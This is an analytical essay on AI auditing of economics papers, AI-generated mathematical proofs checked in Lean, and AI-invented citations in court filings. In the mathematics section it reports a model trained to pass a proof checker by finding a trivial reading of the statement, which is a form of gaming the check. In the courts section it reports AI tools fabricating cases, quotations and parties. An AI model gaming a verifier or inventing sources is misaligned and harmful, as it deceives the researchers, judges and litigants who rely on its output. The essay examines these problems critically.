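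Economists have long scrutinised Zucman's older papers, so there is good reason to expect that they would have found the worst errors. That argument does little to defend the British tax estimate, which was three months old and, as EconoTimes notes, came from a discussion document that had not been peer reviewed. But Zucman could hardly have answered every charge, since 2,035 replies at one hour each would take more than a year of full-time work.

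No named expert appears to have published a check of the specific allegations by early December 2026. Kelkar points out that outsiders could not check the audit itself, because its author shared no data or code. The later version of the site fits his account. Its introduction describes the method and its list of papers links to detailed findings, but neither names an author or provides the agents' instructions or code. Readers therefore can't tell whether the author told the agents to look for overstated claims, or how many problems both auditors found separately. That number would be especially useful, since a problem that two models found independently is more credible than one that only the third agent noticed.

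Anonymity matters less for charges that readers can test, such as the calculation about British wealth, which is right or wrong whoever did it. It matters more for the totals, because readers have to trust someone who loses nothing if they are wrong. Cowen endorsed the audit under his own name, calling it "both extensive and thorough", but his post doesn't mention checking any of the allegations.

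### Pielke and Kelkar

Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who says that the cost of independently checking research has collapsed, sees the dispute as the start of a "replication revolution". He used Claude to repeat and extend an analysis from a paper he published in 1999. He found that some of the work still needed expert judgement, and he expects difficulties for journal editors, but he is hopeful. He proposes that replicators should accept the same scrutiny as the original authors, so that others can replicate the replication. The anonymous auditor didn't do this, which Pielke considers "enough to ignore the exercise".

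Kelkar draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He is hopeful about AI checking only where authors and checkers cooperate. He considers the Cowen–Zucman dispute an example of checking between opponents, from which "nothing has been gained", and expects more such checking to fragment science further unless scientists reorganise how they publish.

Pielke's rule is sensible for the audit's totals but too strict for its individual claims. A journal that followed it would have to ignore the British tax calculation, which an economist could probably check in an afternoon. Kelkar's verdict also seems premature, since some of the allegations may turn out to be correct. But his larger worry depends on how often AI auditors are right and who has to deal with their mistakes, not on this one case.

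### How often AI agents get it right

Pielke is clearly right that checks have become easy to produce. For *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (2026), Abel Brodeur and 375 coauthors re-ran the analyses of 110 articles. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026), by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, covered 4,452. Their LLM workflow used replication packages, the data and code that many economics journals require authors to deposit. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

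This sounds much worse than the result in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), where a similar workflow succeeded for 87% of 92 studies and failed only where the replication materials were incomplete. But that workflow checked at most three statistical estimates per study, while Schwartz and colleagues looked for discrepancies across whole articles. If each check has a small chance *e* of turning up a discrepancy, and the checks are independent, then for *k* checks

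chance of at least one discrepancy = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

With *e* at 1%, a paper with three numbers to check has a 3% chance of a discrepancy, and a paper with 150 has a 78% chance. Equally careful authors could therefore produce both results. A discrepancy might also be a rounding slip in an appendix, so the 78% doesn't measure how much of economics is wrong.

AI has improved quickly at finding real errors. In 2024, Brodeur and others assigned 288 researchers to teams and gave each team up to seven hours to reproduce a study's results and look for coding errors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, ChatGPT-assisted teams 91%, and ChatGPT-led teams only 37%. The human-only teams also found more major coding errors than the assisted teams.

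Those figures are now out of date. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that an AI verifier finds, in papers evaluating public policies. Recall rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. The 99% is for papers with one error each, and recall falls when a paper has several. Errors in economic theory may be harder to find. Alexis Akira Toda, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), tested several models on four published theory papers with known errors. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, though newer models may do better.

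An auditor with high recall can still raise many false alarms. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on these. It tested AI agents on 48 papers whose results had already been reproduced in full by the Institute for Replication, a network that organises such checks. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code or results. The best agent got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, and its estimate fell within the original's margin of error more than 80% of the time. Because the original results had already been confirmed, an auditor who treated every mismatch as the authors' mistake would have accused many of them wrongly. Agents should do better with the original code, which the anonymous auditor's agents reportedly had where it was available.

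Agents can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses to test. The agents chose substantially different measures, much as human researchers do, and so reached different results. An agent auditing a paper may report the authors' choice of measure as a problem because it would have chosen another.

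### A small error rate, multiplied

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) proposes a service that would routinely try to reproduce published papers, as a "continuous audit of the scientific record". Suppose such a service audited the 4,452 articles that Schwartz and colleagues covered, and that 10% of them contain a serious error, the share in *The Economist*'s exercise. If the service found 99% of the papers with errors, it would correctly flag 441.

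Suppose also that it makes 50 checks per paper, and that each check has a 1% chance of producing a serious but false charge. This assumed rate is modest, because when Carnegie Mellon compared three AI reviewing tools, between about 5% and 42% of their comments did not hold up. By the formula above, a sound paper has a 39.5% chance of facing at least one false charge. The service would therefore wrongly accuse 1,583 of the 4,007 sound papers, and almost four in five accused papers would be sound.

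Somebody has to check the accusations. The 2,024 cases would require nearly 20 times as many teams as the 103 that took part in the 2024 experiment, if each accused paper needed a similar team. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the verifiers' confidence scores are too unreliable to show which cases people can safely skip.

A second AI that tries to refute each charge, as in the anonymous audit, could help a great deal. The table assumes that the second AI accepts every true charge and 10% of the false ones, but accepts any false charge where it shares the first AI's mistake.

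| Second AI | False charges per check | Sound papers accused | Share of accused papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,583 | 78% |
| Shares half of the first AI's mistakes | 0.55% | 966 | 69% |
| Fully independent | 0.1% | 196 | 31% |

The benefit depends mostly on whether the second AI is an independent check, and outsiders cannot establish whether the agents that audited Saez and Zucman were independent.

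How much trouble a false charge causes also depends on who receives it. When an AI reviews a draft before publication, the authors know their own data and can often dismiss a bad criticism in minutes, without harm to anyone's reputation. This is probably the best argument for Kelkar's distinction between cooperative and adversarial checking. After publication, an editor or an outside expert has to reconstruct the analysis while the charge circulates. Pielke's rule would reduce that work, because others could use the accuser's code to see quickly where the two analyses differ. It would not settle which of two reasonable measures the authors should have used, so journals would still need experts with time to judge those disputes.

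## Computer-checked proofs and human understanding in mathematics

An economist who suspects that Saez and Zucman overstated a result has to weigh their data, assumptions and choice of measure. A mathematician reading a proof only has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In principle, anyone patient enough can establish that a theorem is true without knowing anything about its author. But few people do this, and mathematicians routinely build on theorems whose proofs they have never gone through, trusting the author and a referee who may also have skipped some lines.

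AI is straining this arrangement. Journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told the magazine that AI can be extremely useful, but that its usefulness is becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it". Asking other AI systems for an opinion is of limited help. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent.

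Mathematicians also have a check that doesn't rest on anyone's opinion of a proof.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step. The best known is Lean. Somebody first writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean's language, where every symbol has an exact definition. The formal proof is a chain of steps in the same language, leading from axioms and proven theorems to that statement. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed list of rules. One rule, for example, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

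Writing every step by hand is tedious, so Lean includes programs that fill in routine steps, and LLMs can now write entire formal proofs. These tools don't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Lean is also free, so outsiders can rerun the check on a proof even if only the model's maker can use the model that wrote it.

Translating mathematics into the formal language Lean used to be slow. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and the Fields Medal winner Maryna Viazovska began to formalise Viazovska's proof of the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. They wrote a detailed blueprint in ordinary mathematical prose. Two more people joined over the summer, and in the autumn the project became Hariharan's master's thesis. AI now does much of this work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical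 computer science* presents results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. An unreleased model found the arguments, at a cost of roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices, and then formalised each one in Lean.

### What the kernel can't check

Readers of a Lean certificate still have to trust the kernel and accept the axioms. The kernel might contain a bug, but this is a modest worry because it is small and other programmers have written separate checkers that can check the same proof. Lean's main library uses three axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. A simple command lists the axioms a given proof relies on and shows whether somebody has left a gap marked "to be filled in later".

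The serious risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Subtraction is a good example. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no negatives, yet Lean requires subtraction to return a natural number for every pair of them. Its definition therefore stops at zero. It uses a "predecessor" function, pred, which takes each number to the one before it and takes 0 to 0:

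*n* − 0 = *n*

*n* − (*m* + 1) = pred(*n* − *m*)

With *m* equal to *n*, the second line gives

*n* − (*n* + 1) = pred(*n* − *n*) = pred(0) = 0.

"*n* − (*n* + 1) = 0" is a theorem about the natural numbers in Lean, although the ordinary answer is −1. This is consistent because the minus sign there stands for a different operation from the one taught at school. On the integers, which include negative numbers, Lean also gives −1.

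A convention like this can make a hard theorem trivial. Suppose somebody wants a method for estimating a whole number, and writes in Lean that its error, defined as estimate − truth, is always zero. If both are natural numbers, a method that always answers 0 satisfies the statement, since 0 − truth = 0 in Lean. The kernel would correctly accept the proof because the formal statement is true, but the statement is useless because it doesn't require the estimate to be accurate.

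AI makes such accidents more likely. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, points out that developers can generate huge numbers of problems and use the automatic check as feedback for training. A model trained to pass the kernel's check may well find an empty reading of a statement before it finds a real proof. The Declaration says the difficulty with formal proofs lies in this translation between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about the ten results, adding that they looked good so far.

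The kernel checked those ten proofs independently of the model that wrote them, but the same model also did the translation. People therefore have to check the translation by reading the formal statement and every definition it uses. That is much less work than reading the proof, though it takes someone who knows the subject. Two teams can also write the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, which would catch a slip that only one of them made.

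### Two proofs from autumn 2026

3-SAT is a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The task is to decide whether any combination of answers meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm would still need at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

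On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found. It came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where *o*(*n*) is an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. If so, the model can't have taken it from that release.

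Testing could not have settled this, because the hypothesis is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, and an algorithm might solve a million puzzles quickly and still slow down on larger ones. A track record like the one that justifies relying on AlphaFold 2 would therefore not have been enough, so confidence in the result had to rest entirely on the proof. The simpler proofs added to the assurance from the Lean certificate, because a researcher simplifying an argument about 3-SAT has to work with the real problem and would probably notice if the formal version had defined "running time" in a way that made the result empty.

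The refutation also exposed a limit of certifying theorems one at a time. Many results in computer science have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard". They remain valid, and a kernel would still accept them, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problem is hard. A recent example is a paper by Saha, Xu and Ye, which OpenAI lists among those that grew out of a result its AI had produced in May. They show that a geometric problem requires quadratic time if the stronger version of the hypothesis is true, but that version has now been refuted as well. Somebody has to go through the literature and work out which conclusions still have support.

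The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof in early November on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

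People who have worked on a conjecture for years know what it was supposed to say, so here too human readers can catch the one error the kernel can't detect, a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. Both theorems were famous, though, and experts dropped other work to read the proofs. If an AI correctly proves a minor lemma, the kernel may certify the proof without anyone ever reading it.

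### The Fields Medal winners' declaration

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

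The declaration doesn't dispute that AI can solve major problems. It argues that solving them was only ever a proxy for something else:

1. The purpose of mathematics is conceptual understanding, which people pass on to one another.
2. A famous problem was a good landmark because a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook.
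3. AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and often announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.
4. The mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

Tao has a practical argument for the second point. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises a talk in which he said that engineers and physicists take their mathematics from textbooks and won't search through recent journals. So a theorem that nobody has digested is of little use outside the field, however certain it is. He also thinks that AI succeeds at mathematics largely because people spent centuries building clear definitions and mature theories. In a passage that Willison (2026)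 quotes, he warns that mathematicians may now have reason to stop sharing promising research directions, presumably because a company's model could get there first.

Two mathematicians answered the declaration within days, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand. They routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks building on machine proofs that Lean has verified gives mathematicians more tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds it strange to blame machines for being efficient at what universities reward.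 Departments count papers, and Doğan thinks the medal winners wasted a chance to call for changing that.

Nguyen's precedent is a good one, but the parts of the classification had authors who could explain them, and an AI proof might have nobody who can. This may change, since a model can be asked to explain its own proof, and in mathematics people can check whether the explanation is right. Doğan's point is a harder problem for the declaration. If proofs no longer indicate insight, hiring committees and journals need something else to reward, and the declaration doesn't propose anything. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants "motivated explanations", new and compelling accounts of a piece of mathematics, to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned.

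Little evidence has emerged so far of the damage the declaration warns of. Experts understood the two autumn proofs within days or weeks, but those cases can't show how students are affected. The declaration says that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop a student's skills, and that a problem becomes much less useful for this when a model can solve it overnight. By contrast, András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, rather than keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. The two positions are compatible if students have other good exercises.

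Students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open conjectures, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. After talks between the two sides, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. One candidate on their list of long, hard proofs is that of Walter Feit and John Thompson's theorem on groups of odd order, which runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. A team under Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with the proof assistant Coq in 2012, so nobody has had reason to doubt it for years, but people still want a proof they can follow.

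### Disclosure and authorship

Verifying a proof in Lean does not show where its ideas came from. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) looked for a statement about AI in all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv in two branches of mathematics between 14 and 18 September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
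| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If the statements are truthful, AI helped with the mathematics in 35% to 91% of the papers, depending on how many of the authors who made no statement also used it that way. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Mathematicians are therefore much more open about AI use than the journal authors He and Bu studied, perhaps because admitting to AI help is less risky when readers can check the argument for themselves.

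De Bie wrote to every paper's authors and had received 33 replies when he published his count. Several authors promised to add a statement, while some refused to name the model they had used. He recommends saying which model contributed to which theorem or lemma, and in what role. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, says journals and conferences urgently need to require that kind of detail. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of the year.

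Mathematicians agree much less about who should be named as a paper's author. The Leiden Declaration, which a working group of 16 published in June, reserves credit for people and holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for the citations. OpenAI, by contrast, says that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation. It signs such papers as a company and accepts responsibility for their correctness. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta.

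Each practice has a drawback. Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, concedes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the declaration's position on authorship is a political statement, not a logical deduction. This position can also oblige people to put their names to ideas that weren't theirs. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medal winner, cites it as a reason for not endorsing the declaration. He thinks AI should be eligible for authorship, as Harris reports in *mathematics is not rational really*. OpenAI's practice gives readers someone to hold to account, but it breaks the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, which require authors to be identifiable humans. Listing Claude shows readers how the proof came about but doesn't make clear who will answer questions about it.

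Under a compromise that appeared on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a company should be the author when it uses a model that nobody else has, but once it releases the model, the person using it should be the author and the model is a tool. This rule is easy to apply, but it makes authorship depend on a release date. One of OpenAI's ten results was the existence of non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who says that two public models have since proved the same theorem in their ordinary chat interfaces. If a user had obtained the proof from a public model first, the rule would have made that user the author.

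Scientific American describes two papers on quantum cryptography, by different researchers, that reached arXiv on the same day with proofs of the same result. Both papers credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. In the past, such a coincidence would have been some evidence that the result was right, but here it is much weaker evidence because both teams had consulted the same model.

A human signature on an AI proof matters least for correctness, which Lean can establish without it. Somebody still has to take responsibility for the translation into Lean and for crediting earlier work, and credit has already caused trouble. The key step in the non-sofic proof combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that OpenAI's press release didn't seem to acknowledge, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.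 Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician in the field, thinks those papers show that people had not reached a stalemate, although he grants that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself. Lean can list every theorem that a formal proof uses, but it can't detect an idea that the model learned from somebody's paper and proved afresh.

Honest citation won't fully solve this either. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, notes that mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier results those depend on. As more AI proofs build on human ones, the human names will drop out of the reference lists even if every paper follows the rules.

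### Why most fields have no kernel

Lean's kernel works because mathematicians have already agreed on what a proof may assume. In other fields, disputes are usually about the assumptions themselves. Suppose an economist formalised the dispute over how far the tax rate of the richest 1% of Americans has fallen. Lean could certify Saez and Zucman's figure given their assumption about corporate tax, and the smaller figure given the government agencies' assumption. Both theorems would be correct, but the economists would still disagree about who pays the corporate tax.

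Programs also cannot verify every fact about the world. A program can confirm that a clinical trial's code computes the stated average, but not that the patients took the pills. Replication workflows like that of Schwartz and colleagues help check computations, and a field with plenty of calculation could hand over much of its checking to such tools. Even mathematicians have no program that can decide which theorems deserve a place in a journal. In a report that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, names independent verification as a priority but also lists identifying promising questions among the tasks that will still need human experts.

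## Courts faced with invented citations and machine-generated evidence

Courts rely on people who have a reason to find fault with a legal argument, because no program can check one the way Lean checks a proof. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that she has made reasonable inquiries and believes the law supports it. The opposing party gains if she is wrong. The judge can fine her, throw out the filing or report her to the body that licenses her, and a higher court can reverse the judge. Journals have much weaker checks, since a referee gains nothing by catching a false reference.

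### From six invented cases to thousands

The best-known early case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Lawyers suing an airline over a client's injury used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that supported their argument. They cited at least six that did not exist, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the client's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, in large part because they misled the court after the citations were questioned. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

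Koskinen's worry about responsibility without understanding hardly arises here. Anyone could search for the cases ChatGPT invented and find no record of them, without having to explain why it invented them.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out any invented material that courts didn't notice. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly number fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin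 attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and he doesn't consider the problem a major one.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If the figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found about a quarter of those 944 after 2025 ended. If a similar share is still missing for July to September 2026, the true number for those months would be about 500, which is no decline.

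Even a flat count would be an improvement, because lawyers use AI far more than they did. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts. The researchers estimate that the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI help in Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The estimate is rough, because moving one detector threshold changed the share flagged in one sample from about 10% to about 98%. The researchers therefore calibrated their method with known cases of invented citations.

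Only a tiny share of all court cases are known to involve invented citations. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides an earlier count by the number of US cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets about one documented incident per 41,000 cases. This is a minimum, since it includes only inventions that somebody caught, and many of those cases probably ended before anyone filed a brief citing precedents. The estimate for science by Zhao and colleagues is much higher, but it includes invented references that nobody caught.

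### Who files them and what it costs

Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database in October, when it held 1,492 US decisions. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The early figures are probably too low because Charlotin began collecting only in 2025.

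Lawyers can't avoid the problem just by buying a specialised product. Courts identified the tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. The versions tested are now out of date, and current ones are probably better.

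The typical fine hasn't risen since *Mata*, but the harshest penalties have become much more severe. Vaquill found monetary sanctions in 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and professional sanctions in 116. In one Oregon case involving lawyers, the sanctions came to $110,204, including the other side's fees. A federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. *A Pox On Everyone’s House* (Embry, 2026) reports that a Mississippi court disqualified all four attorneys in one case. A New York federal judge who had already ended a case over invented citations ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

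Other judges are lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of false citations and wanted sanctions.

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of a lawyer's error sets a baseline for the penalty, but that delay, concealment and shifting the blame afterwards often determine how severe it becomes. In one case, the appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have chosen a lighter one if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Rewarding candour gets mistakes corrected quickly, but it also gives lawyers less reason to check in the first place, since one who skips the check and apologises at once may pay very little.

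Courts usually keep the penalty for the lawyer separate from the decision on the client's claim. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). ICML, by contrast, rejected papers because their authors had broken a promise as reviewers.

Invented cases keep reaching courts, although checking whether a case exists takes seconds. CourtListener, a free service of the nonprofit Free Law Project, compares citations with more than 18 million real ones, according to Nadia Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. But the threat of a penalty deters only people who know about it and suspect a mistake, and people representing themselves have no law licence to lose. Even being caught doesn't stop some lawyers. An Alabama attorney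 cited invented cases again after promising not to, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

Courts could instead run the check themselves when a document arrives, an idea that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explore in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* This would catch most invented cases, whoever filed them. It would also flag some real cases that are missing from the database, so someone would have to review each alert.

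### The English warning

In April 2025 an English judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, heard a homeless man's claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The claim relied on five cases that did not exist, and nobody has given an accepted explanation of where they came from, as Regan (2025) notes in *The insider*.

Two senior judges then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court, an offence that can lead to prison. They heard the case alongside a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. Their ruling of 6 June, the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The judges said guidance alone was not enough and the leaders of the profession had to take practical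 steps. They also listed the courts' powers, from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They did not start contempt proceedings in either case, but warned that their leniency towards the barrister in *Ayinde* was not a precedent.

The warning has not ended the problem. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

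Many of the people responsible represent themselves, often in employment tribunals, and have probably never heard of *Ayinde*. But a senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian, which understands that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. People can therefore rely on an LLM without deciding to use one. Requiring them to read what they cite would help in such a case, unlike requiring them to disclose AI use.

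### Real cases, false law

A citation can also be wrong when the case is real. According to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law, which are harder to discover.

In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed real cases. The lawyer who had signed it admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa, the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place.

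The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, relied on their work, and filed the brief without reading the cases himself. The judge fined him $2,500 and excused the firm because of its safeguards. The court could punish him because he had signed the brief, but his signature was poor evidence that he had read the cases.

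Nadia Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Someone reading the case carefully |
| A later decision has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand |
| The argument is weak or gives away too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

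The checks take much longer toward the bottom of the table. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and it takes half a minute to look up a case and half an hour to read one. Checking that all the cases exist then takes 15 minutes, while checking that they support the argument takes 15 hours. A company fighting over millions will pay for those hours. In a small claim, the opponent may be unable to pay for them, and the judge may not have time to do the reading.

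According to Hicks, when the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, it found that even those from the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Lawyers made all these mistakes before AI. To find out whether AI makes them more common, someone would need to compare AI-written briefs with briefs written by lawyers for the same disputes.

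AI can also distort evidence without inventing a case, so checking citations will not catch every problem. An English police officer uploaded interviews with a victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. According to Bot Mutiny, the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a statement this way, but rejected the offender's attempt to challenge his four-year sentence.

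### Errors from the bench

Judges can also miss invented cases. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court overturned a trial judge's order siding with a party who seemed to rely on invented citations. It appears to be the first known ruling of its kind, according to Belanger (2025) in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*.

In two federal cases that summer, the errors came from the judges' own staff. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after people pointed out mistakes. Neither explained how the mistakes had happened until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley had asked. Both said that a staff member had used AI and the draft had skipped the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

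Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that an intern in Judge Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research on an order that contained invented quotations. Neals had already banned AI for this work, but only orally. He has since put the ban in writing, according to Fox News.

Wingate's order temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. A clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on the draft order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it doesn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

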